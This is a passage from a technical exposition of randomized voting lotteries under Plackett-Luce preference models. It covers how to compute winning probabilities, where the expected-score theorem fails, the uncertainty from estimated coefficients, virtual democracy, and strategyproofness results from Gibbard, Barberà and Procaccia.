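A divides the group. Agents 1 and 3 like it best, but agent 2 ranks it last with probability 0.707. B is the compromise, with fewer expected first places than A but more expected second places. If first place earns 1 point and last place earns 0, which of them leads depends on s, the points for second place. A's expected total is 1.2 + 0.906s and B's is 1.0 + 1.411s, so A leads when s is below 0.396 and B leads when it is above.

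Borda has s = 0.5, which puts B ahead. The harmonic rule also gives second place half the points of first, but it puts A ahead because it gives last place a third of a point. Only the gaps between scores affect which alternative leads, so subtracting 1/3 from every harmonic score and rescaling doesn't change the leader. The scores become 1, 1/4 and 0, so s = 1/4, which is below the threshold.

### The probability of each place

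The harmonic and k-approval figures require the probability that an agent puts an alternative in each place, which cannot be computed from pairwise probabilities alone. With three alternatives, the system can simply add up the probabilities of the six possible rankings. For somewhat longer lists, it can work with sets instead of rankings. The probability that a set fills the top places can be computed from those of the sets with one member fewer, since one of its members must be ranked below the others. For m alternatives, this takes on the order of m × 2ᵐ steps per agent, or about 10,000 for ten alternatives, which is fast enough for a committee with a shortlist.

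However, the number doubles with each extra alternative. *Near-Exact Computation of Independent Chip Model Placement Probabilities for Thousands of Players* (Inariba, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 30. The paper is about poker tournaments, where the standard way to value a player's chips is to assume a Plackett-Luce ranking with the chip stacks as weights and compute the player's expected prize. If points replace the prizes, the same calculation gives an alternative's expected score.

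His solution treats the exponential waiting times as a race of clocks, one for each alternative, which ring in the order of the ranking. Suppose the clock of a rings at time t. Each rival b has already rung with probability 1 − exp(−w(b)t), independently of the other rivals, and a takes place r + 1 if exactly r of them have. Call the probability of this Cᵣ(t). It is the coefficient of zʳ in the product, over all rivals b, of

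exp(−w(b)t) + (1 − exp(−w(b)t)) × z

Averaging over the time at which a rings gives

P(a in place r + 1) = integral from t = 0 to infinity of w(a) × exp(−w(a)t) × Cᵣ(t) dt

For agent 1, A comes second if exactly one of B and C rings before A. The probability of this is the integral of 6e⁻⁶ᵗ[(1 − e⁻³ᵗ)e⁻ᵗ + e⁻³ᵗ(1 − e⁻ᵗ)] over t ≥ 0, which is 6 × (1/7 − 1/10 + 1/9 − 1/10) ≈ 0.324.

With many alternatives, a program evaluates the integral at M fixed times and takes a weighted sum. At each time, multiplying out the product for all m alternatives takes about m² steps. The program then divides out each alternative's own factor to get the product of the others, which takes about m steps per alternative. The total number of steps per agent is therefore proportional to M × m². Earlier researchers avoided the division because rounding errors can grow out of control. Inariba keeps them small by working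 up from the lowest power of z when the alternative's own clock is more likely than not to be still running, and down from the highest power otherwise. When he used only one direction, the calculation overflowed on some of his test cases.

The program is fast enough for any committee. One processor core computed every place for 1,000 players in 0.2 seconds. On problems with known answers and up to 4,000 players, the largest error in a probability was about 10⁻¹⁴. The program assumes that the largest weight is at most a billion times the smallest, which corresponds to a gap in utility of 20.7. Sensible estimates stay well within this limit, but a diverging coefficient may exceed it.

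Some voting rules ignore the order within the top places. The veto rule gives a point for every place except the last, so an agent's expected score for alternative a depends only on the chance that a's rivals fill the top m − 1 places. Jolly and Xavier (2026), in *Rank-Conditioned Sample Reuse for the Plackett–Luce Best-of-K Objective*, use a similar integral, which they credit to Kool and colleagues, for the probability that a given set fills the top K places. For agent 1 and the set {A, B}, the integral gives 0.257 + 0.450 = 0.707, the chance that C is last. They prove no bound on the error of their numerical version, so a group using it should check that the answer does not change when the program evaluates the integral at more points.

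Simulation is the fallback for ranking models without such formulas. It is especially easy under Plackett-Luce. Each alternative gets a time, −log(U) ÷ w, where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sorting the times from smallest to largest gives the ranking. If agent 1's draws for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the times are 0.27, 0.12 and 0.92, and the ranking is B ≻ A ≻ C.

The program should then average the points in the simulated profiles rather than drawing a winner from each and counting wins. In the three-agent case, B leads A under Borda by 0.012. After 10,000 simulated profiles, the standard error of that lead is 0.0086 from counting wins and 0.0023 from averaging points, so counting needs about 14 times as many profiles for the same precision. Very small probabilities are slow to simulate in any case. Inariba estimates that with 4,000 players, measuring a probability of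 0.001 to within 0.1% of its value would take two days of computing.

### Where the theorem stops

Zhao and colleagues call the need for a score "a very mild restriction" and list approval voting, range voting and Copeland's rule among the rules that have randomized versions. All three do, but the theorem as stated does not apply to all of them.

Under approval voting, agents give one point to every alternative they approve of, so the total number of points can vary from profile to profile. For example, suppose a single agent is equally likely to approve of {a} or of {a, b, c}. Alternative a wins with probability 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, so its overall probability of winning is 2/3. Its expected score is 1, and b and c each have an expected score of 1/2, so applying the theorem would give a winning probability of only 1/2 for a. The theorem does not apply because the total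 cannot be taken outside the average when it varies. Range voting, where agents score each alternative on a fixed scale, has the same problem whenever the sum of all scores can vary from profile to profile.

The error shrinks as independent voters are added, because the total then varies less relative to its size. With two voters like this one, the chance that a wins is 0.583, and with ten it is about 0.51. A small committee could avoid the error by giving each agent one point, split equally among the alternatives that agent approves of. This keeps the total constant, so the theorem holds again, but it is a different rule, because approving of more alternatives gives each of them less.

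The other half of the proof fails for Copeland's rule. Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia (2017), in *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning*, define an alternative's Copeland score as the number of rivals it beats in head-to-head majority votes, plus half a point for each tie. Each pair of alternatives yields one point, so the total is constant and the probability of winning is still proportional to the expected score. But the expected scores do not add up over agents, because each majority depends on the whole group's votes and cannot be split into a separate contribution from each agent.

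If the agents' rankings are independent, the calculation is still manageable. In the three-agent case, the agents prefer A to B with probabilities 0.667, 0.25 and 0.556, so at least two of them do with probability 0.491. Repeating this for the other pairs gives randomized Copeland probabilities of 0.414 for A, 0.409 for B and 0.177 for C. For larger groups, the number of agents who prefer one alternative to another has the same mathematical form as the number of clocks that have already rung, so the same product of factors works. Independence does affect the result here. If each of three agents prefers a to b with probability 0.6, a majority does so with probability 0.648 when they are independent and 0.6 when they always agree.

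The theorem is also only about lotteries. If the three agents instead held an ordinary election, counting the points and drawing lots only to break ties, the chances would be different:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality lottery | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| Ordinary plurality | 0.441 | 0.349 | 0.209 |
| Borda lottery | 0.367 | 0.379 | 0.254 |
| Ordinary Borda | 0.405 | 0.446 | 0.148 |

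The alternative most likely to win can differ between the lottery and a majority vote. Suppose one agent is certain to prefer a to b, and two others each prefer a with independent probability 0.28. Then a has an expected 1.56 votes out of 3 and wins the lottery with probability 0.52. It wins a majority vote only if at least one of the two uncertain agents prefers it, which has probability 0.48. When votes are uncertain, a group might elect the alternative most likely to win an ordinary count or the one with the best expected performance. *Most Expected Winner* (2021) treats this choice as a question of principle and proposes the second option. Under a randomized scoring rule, the alternative with the best expected score is always the most likely to win.

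The difficulty of finding that alternative depends on what the group knows about the rankings. *Most Expected Winner* proves that the problem is computationally hard for incomplete preferences in general, but gives practical methods for several families, including the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more it differs from a central one. The theorem breaks the problem down by agent, and the Plackett-Luce model makes each agent's part easy.

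### Drawing a winner without adding up points

A group that has settled on a lottery can run it without computing any of these probabilities. Ebadian and colleagues note that the group can pick an agent at random, pick a place with probability proportional to its points, and elect the alternative that agent ranks there. For three alternatives, Borda gives first place probability 2/3 and second place probability 1/3, so A wins with probability 2/3 × 0.400 + 1/3 × 0.302 = 0.367, as before. Haghtalab and colleagues likewise describe a randomized scoring rule as a mixture of rules that each elect the alternative in one fixed place of a random voter's ranking.

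Randomized Borda has an even simpler procedure, which picks one agent and two alternatives at random and elects the alternative that the agent prefers. It picks each pair with probability 2/(m(m − 1)) and each agent with probability 1/n, which reproduces the Borda formula term by term. Randomized Copeland also picks a random pair, but the whole group decides between them by majority vote.

So a committee could hold an exact randomized Borda election by asking one member to compare two candidates, without a model, a budget or a regular group. The model is worth using when members want to see the winning probabilities before they commit to a draw, or when the member drawn can't be asked. In the second case, the system can replace the missing answer by electing a over b with probability w(a) ÷ (w(a) + w(b)), where w(a) and w(b) are that member's estimated weights for the two candidates.

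*Optimal Voting* gives a third procedure, which works for any scoring rule whose points never rise from one place to the next. Let dₖ be the drop in points from place k to place k + 1, and let dₘ be the points for last place. The lottery is then a mixture of k-approval lotteries, with k-approval getting weight

k × dₖ ÷ (d₁ + 2d₂ + … + m × dₘ)

The rule draws a winner by picking k with probability equal to the weight on k-approval, picking an agent at random, and electing one of that agent's top k alternatives, each with equal chance. For points of 1, 1/2 and 0, which are Borda's points for three alternatives divided by two, *Optimal Voting* calculates weights of 1/3 for plurality (k = 1) and 2/3 for 2-approval (k = 2). In the three-agent case, B wins with probability 1/3 × 0.333 + 2/3 × 0.402 = 0.379.

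Borda behaves differently with a long list. For ten alternatives, k-approval has weight k/45, so plurality contributes only 2 percent of the lottery, and the top-seven, top-eight and top-nine lotteries together contribute 53 percent. This means that more than half the time, the draw does little more than avoid an agent's least-liked alternatives.

The same decomposition explains what happens when a group adds a constant to every place's points. With k = m, every alternative is in the agent's top k, so the draw ignores the rankings altogether and gives everyone's favourites and everyone's last choices the same chance. Adding c points to every place increases only dₘ, the drop after last place. The new lottery is a mixture of the old one and a uniform draw, and the uniform draw gets weight

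m × c ÷ (S + m × c)

where S is the old total of points. With three alternatives, changing Borda's points from 2, 1, 0 to 3, 2, 1 gives the uniform draw a weight of one half, and the winning probabilities move from 0.367, 0.379 and 0.254 to 0.350, 0.356 and 0.294. With ten alternatives, the same change gives it a weight of 2/11.

This is also why the harmonic rule produced the flattest probabilities in the three-agent case. It gives last place a third of a point, which makes 6/11 of the lottery a uniform draw. Subtracting a constant from the score for every position shrinks that share and makes the probabilities less even. The constant can't be larger than the score for last place, because an alternative that every agent ranks last would then have a negative probability of winning.

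## Reading the probabilities and deciding whether to draw a winner

A winning probability combines chance from the agents' random rankings, from the system's uncertainty about the coefficients, and from the draw itself. Suppose a committee of two uses randomized plurality to choose between a and b. In each of these situations, a wins with probability 0.5:

| Situation | Source of the chance | Would more questions help? |
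|---|---|---|
| One member firmly prefers a, the other firmly prefers b | The draw | No |
| Each member would pick a half the time | The rankings | Only asking the members themselves to vote |
| Both firmly prefer the same alternative, but the system can't tell which | The coefficients | Yes, including questions to colleagues |

The main argument for a lottery is that it gives a minority some chance of getting its way. This argument applies only to the first situation. In the third, the lottery has a 0.5 chance of choosing an alternative that neither member wants. A group that adopts a lottery for fairness should therefore first reduce its uncertainty about the coefficients as far as the budget allows.

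A group can also calculate how much each source of uncertainty contributes to the variance of the result. In the three-agent example from the previous section, the top-choice probabilities for A, B and C are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and A wins the plurality lottery with probability 0.4. The variance of the event "A wins" is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the coefficients are known, A's share of the three first places has variance (0.24 + 0.09 + 0.25)/9 = 0.064, so the random rankings account for 27 percent of the total and the draw for 73 percent. If the estimate of A's chance also had a standard error of 0.1, uncertainty about the coefficients would account for 0.1² = 0.01 of the 0.24, or 4 percent.

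### Using the estimate or averaging over the uncertainty

Zhao and colleagues use a single estimate of the coefficients instead of averaging over their plausible values. This tends to make the probabilities too extreme because the formula flattens out near 0 and 1. For example, if an agent's utility for a minus its utility for b is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the chance that the agent prefers a is 0.5 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, for an average of 0.74. Using the mean difference of 2 gives 0.88.

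When the uncertainty is approximately normal, a simple correction is to divide the estimated difference by √(1 + π × variance/8) before using the formula. For an estimated difference of 2, the correction lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.78 if the standard error is 2, but only to 0.87 if it is 0.5. The correction therefore matters most when the system has collected few answers and the standard error is still large.

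For more than two alternatives, the system can draw perhaps 1,000 sets of coefficients from the Gaussian approximation, compute the winner distribution for each, and average the results. The spread of these distributions also shows whether further questions could change the decision. Another question is justified when an average winning probability of 0.74 comes from values near 0.5 and 0.98, but not when all the values are close to 0.74.

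Replacing each agent's probabilities with that agent's most likely ranking is a more serious mistake. *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences* (2016) studies how to find the group ranking with the fewest expected pairwise disagreements when people are unsure of their own preferences. It shows, in theory and on real data, that ignoring this uncertainty can lead to a worse group ranking. The same problem affects lotteries. In the three-agent example, the most likely rankings are A ≻ B ≻ C for two agents and C ≻ B ≻ A for the other.

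| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality lottery, all rankings | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| Plurality lottery, most likely rankings only | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Borda lottery, all rankings | 0.367 | 0.379 | 0.254 |
| Borda lottery, most likely rankings only | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

B loses any chance of winning under plurality and its lead under Borda, because it is often an agent's first choice but never any agent's most likely first choice.

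### The chance of winning an ordinary election

The winner distribution gives each alternative's chance of winning the lottery, which can differ from its chance in an ordinary election. In the three-agent example, A's chance was 0.400 in the plurality lottery but 0.441 in an ordinary plurality election with random tie-breaking. A gets at least two of the three first places with probability 0.35. The three alternatives tie with probability 0.274, and A then wins a third of the time. *Optimal Voting* breaks ties at random because a fixed order would favour some alternatives. The tie-breaking method makes a large difference in such a small group, and breaking ties alphabetically here would raise A's chance to 0.624.

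The gap between the election and the lottery widens as the group grows. Suppose the group contains many copies of each agent, all of whom rank the alternatives independently:

| Copies of each agent | A's chance in the lottery | A's chance in the election |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.441 |
| 100 | 0.400 | about 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | over 0.9999 |

With 1,000 copies, the expected vote count is 1,200 for A and 1,000 for B, and the standard deviation of the difference is only 45 votes. The random variation in individual rankings averages out, so A almost always gets the most votes. The lottery still gives each alternative a chance of winning equal to its expected share of the votes.

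However, a larger group does not average out errors in the coefficients, because all the predictions share them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the true coefficients put B ahead. B then has about a 20 percent chance of winning the election, however many people vote, but A's victory would look almost certain in a forecast based on the single best estimate. The lottery is much less sensitive to this error. If A's probability of winning it is 0.40 under the more likely coefficients and 0.35 under the others, A's overall probability is 0.39.

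### Whether a high probability means high quality

Zhao and colleagues suggest reading the probabilities as a measure of quality, so that an alternative with a winning probability of 0.8 "can be seen as being much better than other alternatives." For a single agent under randomized plurality, this reading is reasonable within the model because the alternative's weight must be four times the total weight of all the others. For a group, a probability of 0.8 may only reflect how many people prefer the alternative. If four of five agents slightly prefer a to b and the fifth thinks a would be a disaster, a still wins with probability 0.8.

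Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, raise a similar objection to a study of kidney exchange by Freedman and colleagues. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient and estimated a weight for each type from the workers' choices. They then used the weights as measures of social benefit to choose between equally large sets of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that a 0.9 probability of preferring a young patient to an old one does not make the young patient nine times as valuable to society.

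Under randomized Borda, no alternative can reach 0.8 when there are three or more. A unanimous favourite gets m − 1 points from each of the n agents, out of a total of n × m(m − 1)/2, so its winning probability is 2/m. In general, the highest possible probability is the number of points for first place divided by the sum of the points for all places:

| Rule | 3 alternatives | 10 alternatives | 50 alternatives |
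|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonic | 0.545 | 0.341 | 0.222 |
| Borda | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Veto | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0.020 |

With ten alternatives, a probability of 0.2 for *a* can mean that every agent ranks *a* first (under Borda) or that one in five does (under plurality). Even if all the agents submit the same ranking of ten, Borda gives their second choice a probability of 0.178, only slightly less than their favourite's. Adding an alternative also changes the probabilities. If agents who all rank *a* first among three alternatives add a fourth that they all rank last, *a*'s Borda probability falls from 0.667 to 0.5, even though they all still rank *a* first.

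Multiplying a Borda probability by m/2 gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent prefers the alternative to a randomly chosen rival, which is easier to interpret. In the three-agent example, this chance is 0.551 for A, 0.569 for B and 0.381 for C. These figures always range from 0 to 1, but they depend on which rivals are on the list and don't measure strength of preference. A group can use them to rank alternatives on the same list, but not to compare this year's best candidate with last year's.

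### Electing the alternative with the highest expected score

A group can also do without a lottery and elect the alternative with the highest expected score, as *Most Expected Winner* proposes. This may not be the alternative most likely to win an ordinary count. Suppose one agent votes by the Borda rule, and the following rankings are equally likely:

- b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d
- c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d
- d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c

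Alternative a is second in every ranking, so it never wins. But it always gets 2 points, while b averages 1.67, c 1.33 and d 1. If the group has to decide before learning the agent's ranking, a is the safest choice under the Borda rule.

*Most Expected Winner* also proves that this alternative minimizes expected regret, the average number of points by which the chosen alternative trails the actual top scorer. The top scorer's average total is the same whichever alternative the group chooses, so minimizing regret means maximizing the chosen alternative's expected score. In the example, a is always 1 point behind, while b is level once and 2 points behind twice, an average of 1.33. The minimax regret method described earlier instead guards against the worst possible ranking, however unlikely it is.

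Some apparent disagreements between the two approaches come from how they treat ties. In another example in *Most Expected Winner*, one voter ranks a first with probability 0.7 and b first with probability 0.3, while the other is equally likely to rank b or c first. If a tie counts as a win for both alternatives, a is the most likely winner, with probability 0.7, but b has the highest expected score, at 0.8 votes. If the voters break ties at random, b is also the most likely winner, with probability 0.40 against 0.35 for a.

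Electing the alternative with the highest expected score still requires choosing a scoring rule. In a test on 6,040 people's preferences among 200 films, *American Beauty* won under plurality and the first *Star Wars* film won under Borda.

### Computing the chance of an election win

A group that plans to hold an ordinary election may still want to know each alternative's chance of winning it. This is harder to compute than a lottery's probabilities, because the winner depends on all the scores together. *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty* (Hazon, Aumann and colleagues, 2012) gives an exact method, which works because many different profiles lead to the same vote counts. The method keeps a table of the possible counts and their probabilities, and updates it one voter at a time. For five key agents and ten alternatives, plurality has only 2,002 possible final counts,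 compared with about 6 × 10³² profiles, so an exact plurality forecast for a committee is easy. Borda is much harder, since each agent has 3.6 million possible rankings.

Hazon and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three voters and four candidates, where each voter has two or three possible rankings. The lottery rows below use the same rankings.

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
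| Ordinary plurality | 0.036 | 0.178 | 0.053 | 0.733 |
| Plurality lottery | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.089 | 0.550 |
| Ordinary Borda | 0.058 | 0.700 | 0.017 | 0.225 |
| Borda lottery | 0.210 | 0.355 | 0.155 | 0.281 |

The election and the lottery have the same favourite under each rule, but that candidate is much more likely to win the election than the lottery. Changing the rule makes more difference because it changes the favourite, which is c₄ under plurality and c₂ under Borda.

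The number of possible counts grows quickly with the number of candidates. In tests of plurality with two possible rankings per voter, the program could handle 1,100 voters with four candidates, but only 100 with seven, before it ran out of memory. Hazon and colleagues prove that when the number of candidates is not fixed, the problem is #P-hard for plurality, Borda, k-approval and Copeland, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

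The proof for plurality uses an election in which candidate a has exactly one vote, wins all ties, and wins the election only if every other candidate also gets exactly one vote. The probability that a wins depends on the number of ways to match each voter with a different candidate whom that voter might choose, and counting such matchings is known to be hard.

For most groups, simulation is good enough. About 9,600 simulated elections estimate an alternative's chance of winning to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of voters or alternatives. This is too imprecise for an alternative whose true chance is 0.1 percent. Kenig and Kimelfeld (2019), in *Approximate Inference of Outcomes in Probabilistic Elections*, show that under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a small error relative to the chance of winning, because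 even deciding whether that chance is above zero is hard. They give an efficient method with this guarantee for the chance of losing. Their hardness argument does not apply directly to Plackett-Luce, where every ranking has a positive probability and so every alternative has some chance of winning, but rare wins still take many simulations to measure.

*Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2021) assumes that the rankings are known but that each voter turns up only with some probability. Computing a candidate's probability of winning then becomes easy under plurality, because each voter can add to only one candidate's total, so the totals are independent. It remains #P-hard under Borda, because each voter who turns up changes several totals at once.

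The expected-score shortcut for lotteries also fails when attendance is uncertain, as it does under approval voting, because the total number of points varies. Suppose one committee member always attends and prefers a, while another attends half the time and prefers b. The expected scores are 1 and 0.5, so the shortcut puts a's chance of winning at 2/3. But if the group draws one ballot from those who attend, a wins with probability 3/4.

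### Decisions based on predicted preferences

Several research groups have used predicted preferences to choose a single winner without a lottery. Noothigattu and colleagues did this with an approach known as virtual democracy. People compare pairs of alternatives in advance, and the system learns a model of each person's preferences and combines these into one summary model. When a decision comes up, the system applies a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model predicts. Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot avoid harming someone, using about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

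If the summary model is Plackett-Luce, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. When alternative a has the highest utility, any ranking that puts a above another alternative b is at least as likely as the same ranking with a and b swapped. Alternative a therefore wins or ties for first under every rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike, and never penalizes an alternative for moving up in a ranking. These rules include plurality, Borda and Copeland.

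The theorem applies to a single Plackett-Luce model, and a group of people with different tastes generally does not follow one. This is why A can lead under plurality and B under Borda in the three-agent example. Averaging the agents' utilities, which means taking the geometric mean of their weights, produces a single model with weights of 3.11 for A, 3.30 for B and 1.82 for C, so B wins under every rule, including plurality. This model does not record that A has more first places or that one agent strongly dislikes A. A group that cares about such disagreements should apply its voting rule to the individual models.

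Ebadian and colleagues describe related work by Kahng and colleagues, who also proposed a virtual democracy system, and by Lee and colleagues, who used the approach to distribute food donations. The donation system used the ordinary Borda rule. Its stakeholders valued that voting is democratic and said the explanations helped them understand the recommendations. Lee and colleagues also identified concerns that a measure of total utility can miss, such as how far drivers must travel and whether donations reach poorer areas.

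Mohsin, Luo and colleagues, in *Making Group Decisions from Natural Language-Based Preferences*, tried to avoid questionnaires by predicting preferences from what people write. They collected 53 online discussions in which people compared two or three colleges, and paid workers to label the preference in each comment. They trained their models on the 40 discussions of two colleges and tested them on the 13 discussions of three. The models predicted the group decision correctly in 7 or 8 of the 13, compared with 6 for a baseline that assumed people prefer whichever college they write about more positively. This difference is too small to show that the models are better.

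The individual comments show why the task is difficult. One parent wrote that their daughter had chosen Harvard over Yale but was happy with both offers. The sentiment scores were zero for both colleges, although the comment clearly reports a preference. Text like this could replace some questions in an elicitation system, but these results are too weak to justify relying on such text for a decision.

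Mohsin and colleagues also studied how often an election with random rankings has the same winner as one that counts each agent's probabilities as fractional votes. For a scoring rule, the fractional winner is the alternative with the highest expected score. Using models fitted to the Moral Machine data, with 1,000 agents and four alternatives, they found that the two winners almost always matched, even when the margin was small. They prove that the probability of a match is at least

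1 − 2 × m! × exp(−d²/(d + 2n))

where d is the margin of victory, roughly the number of votes that would have to change to produce a different winner. With four alternatives and 1,000 agents, a margin of 150 guarantees a match with probability 0.998. With ten alternatives and five agents, the formula gives a negative number for every possible margin, so it guarantees nothing. A large electorate can therefore elect the alternative with the highest expected score and expect a real vote to agree, but a small committee cannot assume this.

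### When to draw a winner

Ebadian and colleagues argue that lotteries suit frequent, low-stakes decisions, and that people generally find them hard to accept for rare, high-stakes ones. They did not test this with users, but they call for studies of whether the people affected find such rules satisfactory.

Repetition makes a lottery's outcomes more predictable. If two people always prefer one alternative and a third prefers another, the minority can expect to win 33 of 100 plurality draws, and will win between 24 and 43 about 95 percent of the time. With only one draw, each side gets everything or nothing. However, repetition doesn't reduce the average loss from choosing worse alternatives, so a small loss on each decision can add up. If the same people meet regularly, they could take turns instead, which would give the minority its third of the decisions without relying on luck. A lottery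 is more useful when the members or the issues keep changing and nobody can keep track of whose turn it is.

For a rare decision, a lottery has an advantage over taking turns because it gives the minority a chance even if no later decision will make up for losing this one. The risk of a bad outcome depends heavily on the rule. If all the agents submit the same ranking of ten alternatives, randomized Borda picks one from the bottom half 22 percent of the time. Randomized plurality can elect only an alternative that somebody ranks first, so here it always picks the shared favourite. But when the system draws from predicted rankings, randomized plurality can elect any alternative, because Plackett-Luce gives each one some chance of being ranked first.

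A lottery is also harder to justify to the people who lose. Ebadian and colleagues distinguish between explaining a procedure and explaining why it produced a particular outcome. A scoring lottery's procedure is easy to explain, but when a candidate loses a job to someone with a lower score, the only explanation anyone can give is that the other person was drawn.

One compromise, also from Ebadian and colleagues, is to draw the winner from the three highest-scoring alternatives with equal probability. In the example where all voters rank ten alternatives in the same order, the winner is always among the top three, compared with 53 percent of the time under randomized Borda. The draw does not depend on how far apart the three scores are, so it makes most sense when they are close.

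A hiring committee makes rare, important decisions, and its members are available to vote. The committee can use the predicted scores to reduce a long list of candidates to a few, then ask its members to rank those few. If it still wants a lottery, it can base the lottery on the members' actual rankings, so that errors in the coefficients affect only who makes the shortlist.

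## Honest reporting and fairness under score-based lotteries

When committee members rank the shortlist themselves, one of them may get a better result by submitting a false ranking. In the five-agent example from Brandt's survey, three agents rank a ≻ b ≻ c and two rank b ≻ c ≻ a, so ordinary Borda elects b by 7 points to a's 6. If one of the three agents who like a best reports a ≻ c ≻ b instead, a and b get 6 points each and c gets 3. If the committee then breaks ties alphabetically, a wins. If it tosses a coin, a has an even chance of winning instead of none.

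Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a limit on rules that pick one winner from the agents' rankings without using chance. If three or more alternatives can win, either the rule is a dictatorship, where one fixed agent always gets their first choice, or some agent can gain by lying in some situation. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, meaning that no agent can ever gain by lying.

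### Why a lottery removes the incentive to lie

Under randomized Borda, the honest rankings in the example give a, b and c chances of 6/15, 7/15 and 2/15. The same lie changes them to 6/15, 6/15 and 3/15. It moves 1/15 from the liar's second choice, b, to their last choice, c, and leaves the chance of their first choice, a, unchanged.

Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, gives a short proof that no lie can pay under any randomized scoring rule. Each agent's ballot determines exactly 1/n of the lottery, and the agent can't change the rest. With three alternatives, points s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ and total S, the ballot contributes

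[s₁ × u(first) + s₂ × u(second) + s₃ × u(third)] ÷ nS

to the agent's expected utility. If a false ranking puts y just above x when the agent prefers x, swapping them changes this by (the difference in points) × (u(x) − u(y)) ÷ nS, which is never negative. A series of such swaps turns any false ranking into the true one, so no false ranking does better. The argument works for any number of alternatives and any utilities that fit the agent's true ranking.

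For example, suppose an agent values a at 10, b at 6 and c at 0. The table gives the agent's expected utility when the draw selects their ballot.

| Reported ranking | Randomized Borda | Randomized plurality |
|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c (true) | 8.67 | 10 |
| a ≻ c ≻ b | 6.67 | 10 |
| b ≻ a ≻ c | 7.33 | 6 |
| b ≻ c ≻ a | 4 | 6 |
| c ≻ a ≻ b | 3.33 | 0 |
| c ≻ b ≻ a | 2 | 0 |

Any lie about the ranking lowers the agent's expected utility under Borda. Plurality ignores second and third place, so the agent has no reason to lie about them or to fill them in carefully. A group that also wants to fit a ranking model to the ballots therefore has some reason to prefer Borda.

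Haghtalab and colleagues define strategyproofness to cover agents with unequal weights, and randomized scoring rules still satisfy it. A committee could double its chair's weight in the lottery without giving anyone a reason to lie about their preferences.

### Which lotteries are strategyproof

Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that a lottery is strategyproof if and only if it meets two conditions whenever one agent swaps two neighbouring alternatives in their ranking. The swap must never lower the moved-up alternative's chance of winning, and it must not change the chance of any alternative outside the pair. Ordinary Borda fails the second condition in the five-agent example, where swapping b and c changed the winner to a.

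His other characterization, the mixture of one-voter and two-alternative rules described in the first section, explains why random dictatorship is special. Call an alternative dominated if all agents prefer the same other alternative to it. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and a strategyproof lottery never elects a dominated one. The mixture can't include a rule that chooses only between x and y, because everyone might prefer a third alternative to both. It also can't include a one-voter rule that sometimes elects something other than that voter's favourite, because everyone else might have the same ranking. The lottery must therefore pick an agent with fixed probabilities and elect that agent's favourite. If it also treats all agents alike, it must be randomized plurality. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

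Barberà's 1979 theorem shows that the strategyproof lotteries that treat agents alike and alternatives alike are built from randomized scoring rules and pairwise rules. Brandt and colleagues define a pairwise rule as equivalent to drawing two alternatives at random and electing one with a probability that depends only on how many agents prefer it to the other, and that never falls as this number rises. Randomized Copeland always elects the one the majority prefers. Randomized Borda elects each with probability equal to the share of agents who prefer it, which is why it is both a randomized scoring rule and a pairwise rule.

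Adding a little randomness to an ordinary voting rule isn't enough to get honest ballots. *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barberà, 1977) proved that a scheme that respects unanimity and leaves little to chance is either manipulable or dictatorial.

These characterizations assume that no agent is indifferent between alternatives. Brandt's survey includes a much more negative, computer-aided result for rankings with ties. With at least four agents and four alternatives, no randomized rule that treats agents alike and alternatives alike can meet two further conditions. First, the rule never chooses a lottery when another would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone, whatever their exact utilities. Second, no agent can lie in a way that benefits them whatever their exact utilities.

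### Electing an alternative that everyone likes less

All five agents in the example prefer b to c, but randomized Borda elects c with probability 2/15. A dominated alternative is most likely to win when everyone ranks it second, and its probability is then 2(m − 2) ÷ (m(m − 1)). This is 1/3 with four alternatives and 0.178 with ten. When all agents submit the same ranking of ten, 80 percent of draws elect a dominated alternative.

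Brandt and colleagues consider whether a small chance of electing a dominated alternative may be acceptable in exchange for a strategyproof rule that isn't a random dictatorship. They show that keeping this chance small requires a rule that is mostly random dictatorship. With ten alternatives, a strategyproof lottery that never gives a dominated one more than a 1 percent chance must be at least 90 percent random dictatorship. With the same number of alternatives, randomized Borda is only 1/45 random dictatorship, and it can give a dominated alternative a chance as high as 0.178, compared with 0.1 from a uniform draw that ignores the ballots.

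However, the comparison with a uniform draw is somewhat unfair to Borda. The dominated alternative with a 0.178 chance is everyone's second choice, while an alternative that everyone ranks last has no chance. A uniform draw gives each of them 0.1. Procaccia accounts for this difference by comparing the winner's expected Borda score with the highest score. By his formula, randomized Borda guarantees 67 percent of the highest score with four alternatives and 56 percent with ten, compared with 50 percent for a uniform draw. He also proves that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee much more than half when the list is long. He suggests that the advantage over a uniform draw may matter for short lists, but concedes that it is hard to call his results a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

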